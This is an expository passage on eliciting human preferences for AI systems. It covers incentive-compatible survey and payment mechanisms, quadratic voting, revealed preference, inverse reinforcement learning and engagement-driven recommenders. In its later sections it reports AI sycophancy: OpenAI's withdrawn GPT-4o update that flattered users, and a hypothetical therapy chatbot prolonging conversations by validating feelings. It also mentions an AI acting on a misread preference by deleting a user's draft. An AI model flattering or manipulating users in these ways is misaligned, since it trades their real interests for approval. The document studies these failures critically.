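The claim that labelers misreport to steer models rests mainly on theory. Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example with biased labelers but document no real case of it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) distinguishes inattentive, strategic and ideologically motivated labelers, but the work it cites on strategic labelers is about designing rules and payments.

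Hao and Duan cite more direct evidence that some paid workers lie. Studies of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, found that a substantial number of workers gave false answers to screening questions, claiming demographic traits, experience or devices they didn't have in order to get better-paid tasks. This doesn't show that workers misreport which output they prefer, since a worker who lies to be hired may have no interest in how the model turns out.

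Users have a greater interest in the result than paid annotators do, and developers have less control over them. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that contracts, performance tests and questions with known answers aren't feasible for anonymous users. It proposes showing each user answers from two models, one known to be better, and judging the user's reliability by which answers they prefer. This could identify people who click carelessly. But a user who wanted to change the model's refusal policy could pass by choosing the better answer on ordinary prompts, and still exaggerate their preferences on the prompts they cared about.

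## Choices with real costs or consequences

The labelers in Whitfill and Slocum's study never had to pay the prices they named, and labelers in RLHF lose nothing by picking the worse output. An operator could attach real consequences to these answers, but consequences can give people a reason to lie as well as to be honest.

Economists have long argued about the role of consequences in surveys on public goods such as parks and clean water. Carson, Groves and Machina, in the Environmental Law Institute's *Stated Preference* (2000), the proceedings of a workshop for the US Environmental Protection Agency, call a question consequential if the respondent thinks her answer might influence a decision and cares about the outcome. If either condition fails, every answer serves her equally well, so economic theory doesn't predict what she will say. She has no reason to lie, but little reason to think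 hard. Carson, Groves and Machina accept that people may tell the truth when nothing is at stake, as some researchers assume, but say that economic theory gives no grounds for believing it.

When an answer has consequences, the respondent has a reason to think about it and possibly a reason to lie. In *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, a commentary on their 2007 paper, Carson and Groves (2011) argue that economists should treat such answers as behavior, much like votes or purchases. The answers can still be untrue, depending on the format of the question.

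### A single yes or no

Suppose the operator of the shared assistant proposes a stricter filter for all subscribers, which would add $3 to everyone's monthly bill. A subscriber who values the filter at $5 gains $2 if the operator adopts it, so she should vote yes. One who values it at $2 loses $1 and should vote no. Neither can gain by exaggerating, because the ballot accepts only a yes or a no.

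Vossler, Doyon and colleagues (2010), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, turned the argument of Carson and Groves into a formal model. In the version published in 2012, Vossler and colleagues list four conditions that together make a truthful vote the best one, whatever others do:

1. The voter cares about the outcome.
2. The authority can make everyone pay.
3. The question is a yes or no vote on a single proposal.
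4. More yes votes never make adoption less likely, and sometimes make it more likely.

The proof takes one line. A false vote changes the voter's expected utility by

(change in the probability of adoption) × (utility with the proposal − utility without it)

If a subscriber wants the proposal adopted, a false no can only lower the probability of adoption, and if she doesn't, a false yes can only raise it. A false answer therefore never increases her expected benefit. This holds even if the vote isn't binding and the operator polls only a sample of subscribers, as long as more support makes adoption more likely.

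Carson, Groves and Machina show how the incentives change with the type of good. The table applies their results to AI assistants and covers people who would want the policy or product if it were free.

| What the answer influences | Is truth the best answer? | Expected distortion |
|---|---|---|
| A new shared policy with a compulsory charge | Yes | None |
| A new shared policy funded by donations | No | People pledge too much |
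| A new product that people can buy later | No | Too many say they would buy it |
| Which of two new shared policies to adopt | Yes | None |

In the two cases where truth isn't the best answer, saying yes helps bring about something, and the respondent can decide later whether to pay for it. If a company will launch the product anyway and is only using the survey to set the price, her best strategy is instead to exaggerate how sensitive she is to price.

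Limiting the operator to one proposal matters for groups A and B. Without that limit, a member of B who prefers x = 1/2 to having no assistant may still vote no if she expects the operator to propose x = 1/3 after a rejection.

Even a truthful yes at $3 shows only that the filter is worth at least $3 to the voter. To estimate how much people value it, researchers have to ask different people to vote at different prices, and Carson and Groves warn that this takes large samples.

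### The gap between stated and real payments

People usually name higher amounts when they don't have to pay them, a difference known as hypothetical bias. Published averages range from about 1.35 to three times the real amount. *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice experiments* (Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, 2025) cites the higher figure.

*Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) combined 115 estimates, from 77 studies, of hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. The bias was larger for expensive and specialty products. It was also larger for indirect methods, which infer what people would pay from their answers about products with different features and prices, than for direct methods, which simply ask them. Marketing researchers had assumed that indirect methods were more accurate. *Quick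 but not dirty*, a summary from the Marketing Center, Schmidt's institute, puts the difference at 10 percentage points. Replacing a stated number with a choice therefore doesn't remove the bias if the choice is also hypothetical.

Carson and Groves consider most of this evidence irrelevant. They argue that many experiments compare real payments with answers to questions that participants know will have no effect, so the results don't apply to surveys that could influence a decision. Many of the other comparisons involve donations or new products, where theory predicts exaggeration. They point out that polls taken shortly before a referendum usually predict the result well, and they cite a large meta-analysis in which survey valuations were, if anything, slightly lower than valuations based on behavior.

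The experiment by Vossler and colleagues tests this defense directly. In Quebec City in 2009, 220 people each voted on 12 tree-planting projects that would cost them between C$10 and C$75. Three of the four groups might have to pay. In the group with the clearest rules, the researchers rolled a die to select one project, then carried it out with a probability equal to its share of yes votes. The fourth group paid nothing but, like the others, knew policymakers would see the results.

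For a typical project, estimated average willingness to pay was C$45.05 in the group with the clearest rules and C$59.63, or 32% more, in the unpaid group. But the difference depended on whether people thought their answers would influence policy. People in the group with the clearest rules would pay about C$3.90 for each additional 100 meters of trees. For unpaid participants who thought their answers would have no influence, the estimate was C$11.80, and it fell by C$2.10 with each step up a six-point scale of perceived influence. Among unpaid participants who saw more than a weak chance of influencing policy, willingness to pay was statistically indistinguishable from that in the paid groups.

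This supports Carson and Groves, but the researchers measured participants' belief in their own influence rather than assigning it at random, so people who trust the government to listen may also differ in how carefully they answer.

Real stakes also led more people to think about strategy. In a paid group that wasn't told how votes would determine the outcome, 25% said they considered how others might vote. In the unpaid group, only one person reported voting strategically. But the three paid groups gave statistically similar valuations, so any strategic voting seems to have had little effect.

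Telling people that their answers matter may be an easy way to reduce the gap. In a meta-analysis by Penn and Hu, this reduced the difference between hypothetical and real spending by 95%, according to Quality Assurance Magazine's *Consumer spending surveys may not tell real story*. Warning people about hypothetical bias is less dependable. Xhakollari and colleagues reviewed 172 articles that used and published such warnings. Only 12 tested whether the warning worked. Three of those found that it did, and four had mixed results.

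### When an early lie pays off later

An operator who wants more information than one vote provides could ask several questions. Vossler and colleagues prove that a series of yes-or-no votes can also be truthful, but only if the operator adopts at most one proposal and each vote affects only the proposal it is about.

Choosing each question based on earlier answers is more efficient, but it means a vote no longer affects only one proposal. Echenique and Prasad (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Active Learning*, show that someone who understands the method may then lie early to get better questions later. Economists usually try to keep participants honest by paying out one of their choices, selected at random. That works when the questions are fixed in advance but can fail when they depend on earlier answers.

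In a version of their example, a participant thinks there is a 70% chance of rain. She has $1 to spend on rain tickets, which pay $1 if it rains, or dry tickets, which pay $1 if it stays dry. She can buy fractions of tickets, and both kinds cost $1 at first. If she buys a rain ticket, the experimenter learns that she thinks rain is more likely. To find out how much more likely, the experimenter raises the price of rain tickets to $1.33 and lowers the price of dry tickets to $0.67. If she buys a dry ticket first, the prices move the other way.

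| First choice | Expected value of first choice | Expected value of second choice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rain (honest)** | $0.70 | $0.53 | $0.61 |
| **Dry (a lie)** | $0.30 | $1.05 | $0.68 |

After the lie, $1 buys 1.5 rain tickets instead of 0.75. She loses 40 cents on the first choice but gains about 52 on the second, so she comes out ahead on average even though the experimenter is equally likely to pay out either choice. A subscriber could do the same to an operator who adjusts prices. If she turns down a filter she would gladly buy at $3, the operator may make the next offer at $2.

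Echenique and Prasad also study a common procedure that offers someone a rising sum of money in place of a lottery ticket, stops when she accepts, and then carries out her choice on one of the offers, picked at random. Suppose she values the ticket at 50 cents and the offers start at 10 cents and rise by 10 cents at a time. If she accepts 50 cents, her expected payment is worth 50 cents to her. If she holds out for 60 cents, five of the six offers give her the ticket and one gives her 60 cents, so her expected payment rises to about 52 cents.

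This case has two proposed remedies. Under fairly mild assumptions, people who value the ticket more also demand more for it, so the experimenter can work backward from the reported value to the true one. Alternatively, the experimenter can make the payment depend only on the final decision, in a way that removes the incentive to lie, and then halve the range of possible values with each question. Finding a value between $0 and $1 to the nearest cent takes about seven questions.

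Truthful adaptive methods also exist for more general preferences, but they can require an enormous number of questions. Echenique and Prasad's method needs far fewer when it only has to learn how likely someone thinks various events are. With high probability, nobody can gain more than a small chosen amount by lying, and the method doesn't need many more questions than a fast one that ignores incentives.

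### Naming a price

The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, published in 1964, gets an exact valuation from a single question. Suppose a subscriber wants a month's access to a model that rarely refuses requests:

1. She states the highest price she would pay.
2. The seller draws a price at random, with every amount from $0 to $20 equally likely.
3. If the price is no higher than the amount she stated, she buys access at the drawn price. Otherwise she pays nothing and gets nothing.

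If access is worth $12 to her and she says so, her expected gain is $3.60. If she says $16, she might have to pay $15 for something worth $12. If she says $8, she might miss the chance to buy it for $10. Either lie reduces her expected gain to $3.20. Her answer determines whether she buys but not the price she pays, so she does best to buy exactly when the price is below her true value.

This works for private goods because one person can buy access while another goes without, but a refusal policy applies to everyone. Suppose two subscribers would benefit from a change in the policy, one by $12 and the other by $4. The operator draws a random total cost, adopts the change if their stated values add up to at least that cost, and splits the bill equally. The first subscriber wants the change at any total cost up to $24, since her half would be at most $12. The second wants it only up to $8.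 If both are honest, the operator adopts the change at any cost up to $16. The first therefore has a reason to overstate her value, and the second has a reason to understate his.

Charging each subscriber the amount they state would not help, because each would then try to leave the bill to the other, a problem known as free riding.

The operator could still use the procedure to sell private access to different versions of the assistant. But the price a subscriber will pay for her own access reveals what she wants for herself, not how she wants the assistant to treat other people. She might be unwilling to pay for a filter on her own account but care a great deal about having one on everyone else's.

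### Charging groups for their influence

For a shared policy, the operator can charge each party for the cost its influence imposes on others. This is the idea behind the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which is partly named after the same Theodore Groves. Suppose A and B report how much three refusal policies are worth to them in dollars:

| | Strict | Balanced | Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
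| **Group A** | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| **Group B** | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| **Total** | 50 | 80 | 60 |

The operator chooses the balanced policy because it has the highest total value. Without A, the operator would have chosen the strict policy, which is worth $50 to B, while the balanced policy is worth $40 to B, so A pays the $10 difference. By the same reasoning, B pays $20. After paying, A is $30 better off and B is $20 better off.

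If A falsely claims that the permissive policy is worth $90, the operator chooses that policy. The lie would raise A's benefit from $40 to $60 if there were no charge, but A must pay the $50 that B loses, which leaves A with $10. The operator can't simply return the money it collects, because refunds that depend on the reports could give the groups a new reason to lie.

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to language models. Each group reports its size and a reward model that scores possible outputs. The developer then trains one model to maximize the groups' total value, minus a penalty for moving too far from the initial model.

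Without payments, groups can usually gain by misreporting, even if they can't inflate all their scores. Sun and colleagues require each group's scores either to add up to 1 or to have a maximum of 1. A group that places some value on every output can still gain by understating the value of its least favorite, which pushes the model toward outputs the group prefers.

Under the payment rule, each group pays the difference between how well the developer could have served the other groups without it and how well the final model serves them, taking the training penalty into account. Every group then does best by reporting both its preferences and its size truthfully, and no honest group ends up worse off than if it had received and paid nothing. For common training penalties, any other payment rule that keeps groups honest can differ from this one only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's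 own report.

To calculate the charges exactly, the developer has to train an additional model for each group, showing what would have happened without it. With ten groups, that means 11 training runs instead of one. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts:

- The developer can compare the final model with versions saved during training. This needs no further training but no longer guarantees honesty.
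- The developer can stop the additional training runs early. This preserves the guarantee, but the developer may end up owing a group money.

Tests of the rule used Llama-2 7B, a small language model. In one test, one group valued harmlessness and the other humor. In another, the groups valued different qualities in summaries. Without the charge, a group that exaggerated its size or how much its preferences differed from the other group's got a model it liked better. With the charge, honesty was best in every case shown. The groups were simulated, so the tests confirm that the rule works as designed but don't show whether real organizations would understand or trust it.

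*Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias et al., 2024) applies related payments to advertisers who want to influence a model's answers. The method samples candidate answers from an existing model and chooses among them according to the advertisers' reports, which avoids the cost of training. With enough samples, the result approaches what an ideally trained model would produce.

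Such charges have two limits in the case of A and B. Sun and colleagues' rule requires an objective that adds up the groups' values, so it doesn't apply to the Nash solution, which multiplies them, or to methods that protect the worst-off group. The rule also assumes that groups don't coordinate. Suppose A consists of two organizations that each claim the permissive policy is worth $100 to them. Either claim alone outweighs B's $50, so neither organization changes the outcome on its own, and neither pays.

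Kleine Buening and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that payments are often impractical. Developers normally pay labelers for their answers, and it would be hard to persuade labelers to pay for influence instead.

### Quadratic voting

In quadratic voting, people buy votes with credits and don't have to report a utility. Buying n votes on one decision costs n² credits, so two votes cost 4 credits and ten cost 100. Because each vote costs more than the last, few people find it worthwhile to buy a huge number, but those who care more buy more.

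Suppose a subscriber has 100 credits to spend on votes in two decisions, one about refusals and one about the assistant's tone, and the votes she buys on each decision cost the square of their number in credits. Getting the result she wants is worth four units to her on tone and three on refusals, and she thinks an extra vote is equally likely to change either result. Her best choice is to buy eight votes on tone for 64 credits and six on refusals for 36, which matches the ratio of her preferences. If every vote cost one credit, her best choice would be to spend all 100 on tone.

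The system can solve the earlier problem of policies P and Q, where 51 people slightly prefer P and 49 prefer Q 50 times as strongly. If the 49 buy ten votes each and the 51 buy a fifth of a vote each, Q wins by 490 votes to about 10. But this works only if the credits have some other use. If the choice between P and Q is the only decision and leftover credits are worthless, everyone buys ten votes and P wins by 510 to 490, as it would under majority rule.

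Some experimental evidence is encouraging. *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting* (Casella and Sanchez, 2019) surveyed two samples of California residents about four ballot proposals and used the answers to simulate thousands of elections. Quadratic voting let minorities win more often than majority rule did and raised average welfare. But it also produced more minority victories that reduced welfare than storable votes, a system that gives voters extra votes to distribute among decisions.

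In "I Can Show What I Really Like" (2021), Cheng and colleagues compared quadratic voting with ordinary rating scales in two online experiments. When participants had enough credits, their votes matched their choices in tasks with real incentives more closely than their ratings did. Neither experiment shows how organized groups would behave in a dispute over a policy that will apply to them.

If the subscriber learns that the decision on tone is already settled, her best strategy is to spend all her credits on refusals and buy ten votes there. Her votes would then reflect where she expects to make a difference rather than what she cares about most.

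Voters can also collude. Suppose one voter cares only about refusals and another only about tone. Acting alone, each spends 100 credits to buy ten votes on the decision they care about. If they agree to buy seven votes each on both decisions, each spends 98 credits and gets 14 votes for their preferred outcome. Fake accounts are even more effective if people buy credits with money. Ten votes from one account cost 100 credits, but one vote from each of ten accounts costs 10 in total.

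### Intensity and ability to pay

The amount of money people offer for something depends on how much they have as well as how strongly they feel. Suppose two subscribers care equally about access to an assistant, and each would give up 1% of their income for it. One earns $1,000 a month and would pay $10, while the other earns $10,000 and would pay $100. Both can answer the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak question truthfully, but an operator who uses the amounts to measure how strongly they feel will conclude that the second cares ten times as much. In quadratic voting with money, the second would buy about ten times as many votes.

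In the Quebec experiment too, participants with higher incomes were willing to pay more for the same trees, and those with larger households were willing to pay less. A no vote may mean that someone doesn't want a project or that they can't spare the money.

Giving everyone the same number of credits removes the advantage of wealth, but credits show only how much someone cares about one decision compared with others. A person who hardly cares about any of the decisions can cast as many votes as someone who cares deeply about them all. Asking people to give up time instead of money has a similar problem, since an hour is harder to spare for someone with two jobs than for someone with none.

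Payment rules that maximize total value in dollars give richer groups more influence even when everyone is honest. Suppose group A became rich enough to value each policy at ten times as many dollars, though its members felt no more strongly than before. Their values would be $0, $400 and $600. The permissive policy would then have the highest total, and A would get it by paying $50, while B would get a policy it values at $0.

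Rescaling one party's values doesn't affect the Nash solution, so it would still give the balanced policy. However, Sun and colleagues' charge doesn't work with that solution.

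## Inferring preferences from past choices, and the errors in doing so

An operator can infer preferences from choices people have already made, such as buying subscriptions, changing settings or giving up on requests, without arranging new ones. These choices had real consequences for the people who made them. If people chose before anyone planned to use the records, they had no reason to mislead. But the operator can infer the wrong preferences even when everyone behaved naturally.

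### Checking that choices are consistent

Economists start by asking whether all of a person's choices could have come from one set of preferences. Suppose a member of group A spends $100 a month on hours of fast computing and technical support:

| | Price of computing | Price of support | Computing bought | Support bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **January** | $1 | $2 | 20 hours | 40 hours |
| **February** | $2 | $1 | 40 hours | 20 hours |

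In January, she could have bought February's combination for $80 and spent the other $20 on more of either good. She didn't, so she apparently preferred January's combination. But in February, she could have bought January's combination for $80 and chose February's instead. No utility function that rises with both goods can explain both purchases.

If she had instead bought 60 hours of computing and 20 of support in January, and the reverse in February, she would pass the test. But she would pass only because each combination would have cost $140 in the other month, so her purchases don't show which she prefers. With more months of data, the test also checks for longer loops, where she prefers a first combination to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

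Sydney Afriat proved in the 1960s that passing this test is enough. Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012), in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, state his theorem roughly as follows: if some utility function that rises with every good can explain a finite set of purchases, then one that is also concave and piecewise linear can explain them.

The theorem creates a problem for an operator who wants to calculate the Nash solution. Purchases like these can never show that someone's utility isn't concave, because some concave function will always fit them equally well. They also can't show how concave it is. Suppose x is the share of borderline requests the assistant answers. If members of A always take the highest x on offer, their utility could be √x or x, which lead to different Nash solutions.

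Zadimoghaddam and Roth also note that explaining past purchases is easier than predicting new ones. Many utility functions fit any finite record of purchases, so in general none of them can be trusted to predict the next one. They make prediction possible by allowing only simple functions, such as linear ones. In their model, each good is in limited supply, and a buyer with linear utility first buys whatever gives her the most value per dollar. If the full supply of computing costs three times as much as the full supply of support, and she still takes a larger share of the computing, she must value the full supply of computing at least three times as highly. Each purchase narrows the possible ratios, and the number of purchases needed for prediction grows roughly with the square of the number of goods.

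But an operator who assumes linear utility doesn't learn the curvature. Group A would then get x = 1/2, the outcome it could otherwise get by lying about its curvature. Zadimoghaddam and Roth extend their method to some curved utilities, but must limit how sharply these bend.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

A person using an assistant makes a series of choices, each affecting the next. Inverse reinforcement learning infers preferences from such a series. As *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains, it usually represents preferences as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. An observer looks for a reward function that would make the person's behavior optimal or nearly optimal.

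Many reward functions may fit the observed behavior, so the observer needs a way to choose among them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes two approaches. The earliest algorithms looked for the reward function under which the observed behavior beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Most later ones assume that the probability of a person choosing an action rises exponentially with the action's value. With two actions, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, except that an action's value includes the value of whatever is likely to follow from it.

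For example, a user whose request has been refused can rephrase it once or give up. Suppose the effort of rephrasing lowers her utility by 1, an answer raises it by r, and rephrasing works half the time. Then rephrasing is worth r/2 − 1 to her on average, and giving up is worth 0. An observer who sees her rephrase and assumes she chose well concludes that r is at least 2.

Both this method and the consistency test depend on assumptions about three things:

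- **Options.** A user who never turned on a strict filter may not have known it existed. If the observer thinks she rejected it, she will seem to want more borderline answers than she does.
- **Beliefs.** Suppose the user thinks rephrasing works half the time, but it really works one time in ten. An observer who assumes she knows the odds will conclude that the answer is worth at least 10 to her, instead of 2.
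- **Mistakes.** In its strict form, the consistency test allows none, so one careless purchase can make a sensible person fail. Inverse reinforcement learning usually allows random mistakes, which average out over many choices, but systematic mistakes don't.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. She underestimated the work, as people usually do. But an observer who allows only for random mistakes can't tell whether she underestimated the work or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. An observer who assumes the wrong bias may do worse. If he thinks she gives too much weight to immediate pleasure, he might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night. Shah and colleagues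 note that an AI system shouldn't act on such a mistake by deleting her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

One response is to estimate the bias along with the preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) does this for people who may have false beliefs or give in to temptation, and finds that a few actions often fit several explanations. Knowing someone's bias can make their preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person keeps away from a dangerous hole whichever of two nearby rewards is larger, so an observer can't tell which one she wants. An optimist risks going straight for the larger reward, which shows the observer her preference.

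According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), removing all such ambiguity and error will never be realistic, except possibly in very narrow domains. This matters less if the goal is only to copy an expert, since a wrong reward function may still produce the right behavior. But the operator of a shared assistant needs the utilities themselves, because the agreement is calculated from them.

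### Choices compared with written instructions

Past choices can still be a better guide than what people say. Ellis and Huang tested this with 267 adults in the United States. Each subject chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. Ellis and Huang gave the 13 choices to one copy of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 and the instructions to another. Each copy then predicted the subject's choices in 13 new pairs. Each subject's bonus depended on one randomly drawn decision, made either by the subject or by an agent, so subjects had good reason to choose carefully and write clearly.

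| What the agent received | Later choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the subject | 65% |
| The subject's instructions | 71% |
| Instructions an AI model wrote from the subject's choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Two choices were enough to match the instructions if neither lottery in each pair was obviously better, but two easy choices, where one lottery clearly was, raised accuracy only to 68%.

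The differences are small, partly because an agent that knew nothing about the subject was already right 65% of the time. The third row helps explain them. The AI-written instructions did about as well as the choices, so it must be possible to put most of the useful information into words, but the subjects didn't manage to. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, against 1,546 for the AI-written ones. The subjects' instructions used words such as "highest" and "chance" five times more often, while the AI-written ones used words such as "expected" and "value" seven times more often.

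Choices gave more accurate predictions than instructions for 46% of subjects and less accurate ones for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. When subjects had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, which is not statistically different from chance. If an operator let members of A and B decide between describing their wishes and handing over their records, it could therefore expect many of them to pick the worse option.

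Unlike ordinary purchases, the lottery choices also give evidence, under expected utility theory, of the curvature of a person's utility function, which the Nash solution needs. Ellis and Huang fitted a standard model with a single parameter for risk attitude to each subject's choices. It predicted 75% of later choices, about as many as the AI agent did.

However, an operator would need the curvature of people's utility over x, which may be quite different from the curvature of their utility over money. People have probably never chosen between a guaranteed refusal policy and a lottery over refusal policies, so the operator would have to set up such choices.

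Some people's choices don't fit any utility curve. Subjects in one set of questions chose between a certain prize and an 80% chance of a larger one, and then between a 25% chance of the smaller prize and a 20% chance of the larger one. Someone who takes the certain prize in the first question values it more than 80% as much as the larger one, but choosing the larger prize in the second question implies that she values the smaller one less than 80% as much. Three-quarters of the subjects reversed themselves in this or a related way at least once, although carelessness could explain some of those cases. Each additional reversal was associated with a drop of about 4 percentage points in the accuracy of the instructions and 2.6 points in the accuracy of the choices. Choices were therefore most useful, compared with instructions, for the people whose utilities would be hardest to enter into the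 Nash formula.

None of this shows that choices are more honest than instructions, since the subjects earned more if the agents understood them. The result could reverse if the subjects gained from being misunderstood.

### Preferences or irrationality?

Ellis and Huang counted a prediction as correct if it matched what the subject did later. If a subject made the same mistake in both rounds, an agent that repeated the mistake would get credit for it. To separate what people want from their mistakes, an observer needs to know how people's wants lead to their choices, including the mistaken ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer can never learn this from behavior alone.

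They describe a person as a pair, made up of a reward function and a "planner" that turns any reward function into behavior. The planner includes all of the person's reasoning, biases and bad habits. An observer sees only the behavior that results. Applied to a subscriber who turns on a strict filter every time she uses an assistant, their construction gives at least five explanations:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
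|---|---|
| Fewer harmful answers | Sensibly, with some ordinary human biases |
| Nothing at all | By fixed habits that ignore what she wants |
| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly |
| To avoid doing exactly what she does | As badly as possible |
| More harmful answers | With the planner from the first row, aimed at the opposite of what she wants |

All five predict the same behavior in every situation, so watching her for longer wouldn't help. Any reward function is compatible with any behavior, since a possible planner could ignore the reward and still produce that behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever the AI system then does, its loss under some reward function will be at least half the worst possible loss.

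Scientists often handle this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and argue that this doesn't help here. Given a program for the subscriber's behavior, the explanations in the middle three rows take only a few more lines. The explanation in the last row is the one in the first row with two minus signs added. They argue that the first row needs much more information because it has to specify how strong each bias is. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic account of human biases would have to include details like that.

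This last step is the weakest part of the argument. The realistic explanation may be long, but human behavior is also complicated. The shortest program that produces it might work by representing a person's goals and biases. Similar reasoning would count against finding the laws of physics, since a "law" that lists everything that happens also fits all the evidence. The problem of the minus signs is harder to dismiss. The first row is at most slightly simpler than the last, yet an AI system acting on the last would do the opposite of what the subscriber wants.

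People work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable behavior, and that people can't have learned these assumptions from observation alone. The two researchers call them *normative assumptions* and suggest that an AI system might need only a few.

Shah and colleagues tried out some assumptions of this kind on simulated agents moving around a grid. The agents had various biases, such as overconfidence or looking only a few steps ahead. Shah and colleagues assumed that each agent plans in the same way across similar tasks, and also made one of two further assumptions:

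- The observer knows what the agent wants in some of the tasks. A neural network can then learn the agent's planner from those tasks, and use it to infer what the agent wants in the others.
- The agent's planning is close to perfect. The network then starts from perfect planning and learns the agent's planner and goals together.

Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one. But the neural network planned imprecisely, which reduced performance far more than learning the bias improved it. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable future, AI systems will need to combine learning from data with what researchers already know about human biases.

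Another option is to inspect the mind itself, which Armstrong proposed as a remedy for lying by AI agents. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls a confident opponent, Bob. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will win. Or she may be attracted to him, have judged from his manner that he will win, and want to flatter him by losing. Her action is the same in both cases, but the outcome she wants is the opposite. An observer who could read her reasoning as a program could tell the two cases apart only if they also knew what each variable in the program stood for.

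Groups that share an assistant can also disagree about the normative assumptions. If B's members often switch their filters off late at night, A can say this shows what they really want, and B can call it weakness. The operator can't tell from the record alone which group is right.

### When people regret what they chose

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, study this kind of weakness on online platforms. They compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. The platform they consider is designed only to make users happy, not to earn advertising revenue, but it fails because it treats the time people spend as a sign of how much they benefit.

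In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and only the reflective side's benefit counts. After each item, such as a post or video, there is a probability q that the reflective side still wants more. There is also a probability p that the item triggers an impulse to see the next one, which the reflective side cannot stop. An item is worth v on average while the reflective side is interested and nothing afterward, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. If the user visits at all, the averages per visit are:

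- Benefit: (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)
- Items viewed: 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit the user wanted, and the second covers the time after that, when she keeps going on impulse. With v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.8, more compulsive content has these effects:

| Chance that an item triggers the impulse | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
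| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 2/3 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 3/4 | 0 | 0 |

As the content becomes more compulsive, visits get longer but users benefit less. Once p passes about 0.71, the user's reflective side expects to lose from each visit and stops coming, so the platform suddenly loses a user whose visits had only been getting longer. Better content could have produced the same growth. If the platform had kept p at 0 and held the reflective side's interest for seven items on average, the user would also have viewed seven items, but with a benefit of 3.5 instead of 0.5. The platform can't distinguish these cases by the length of visits.

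A platform can't give users what they want just by avoiding everything that appeals to impulse, since some compulsive content is also more valuable to them. A user's decision to visit is better evidence of her preferences than how long she stays, because her reflective side makes that decision. The same may be true with an AI assistant. A filter that a user sets in advance is probably better evidence of what she wants than how often she later tries to get around it.

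In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared what Twitter's engagement-based algorithm selected with what users said they wanted. They showed users posts the algorithm had picked for them, along with the latest posts from accounts they followed, and asked what they thought of each. The algorithm favored emotional posts and posts hostile to the other political side, which users said made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts it selected. Ranking posts by users' stated preferences reduced the anger and hostility, but it may also have reinforced echo chambers.

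Chatbots can have the same problem. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, extends the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, and suggests that a therapy chatbot might keep conversations going by validating users' feelings, even if this delays their progress. (Some users would notice and change their behavior to steer the system.)

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model days after releasing it because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and noted that user feedback can favor agreeable answers.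 Before the release, a small-scale trial suggested that users liked the new model, but some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI went with the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

A thumbs-up is partly a statement and partly a choice, and the episode doesn't show which part caused the problem. OpenAI also named other possible causes. But the feedback could have been misleading even if no user was strategic, because users could sincerely approve of each flattering answer and still not want an assistant that flatters them.

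Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective side's preferences as the real ones, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues question whether it holds for everyone in *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022). People have preferences about their own preferences, and some feel that their true wishes emerge in emotional moments rather than calm ones. On this view, the operator would have to ask each person which choices should count, and would then be relying again on the stated preferences that the records were meant to replace.

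Franklin and colleagues also note that behavior can create preferences as well as express them. A recommender system that nudges people toward certain content may change what they like and then treat the change as confirmation. If group B's members used an earlier assistant that refused many requests, that may be partly why they prefer strict refusals. Franklin and colleagues add that recommender systems have largely stopped using people's ratings because ratings predicted behavior less well than past behavior did. But past behavior will usually be the best predictor of future behavior, even when people regret what they did.

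### Choices about oneself and rules for others

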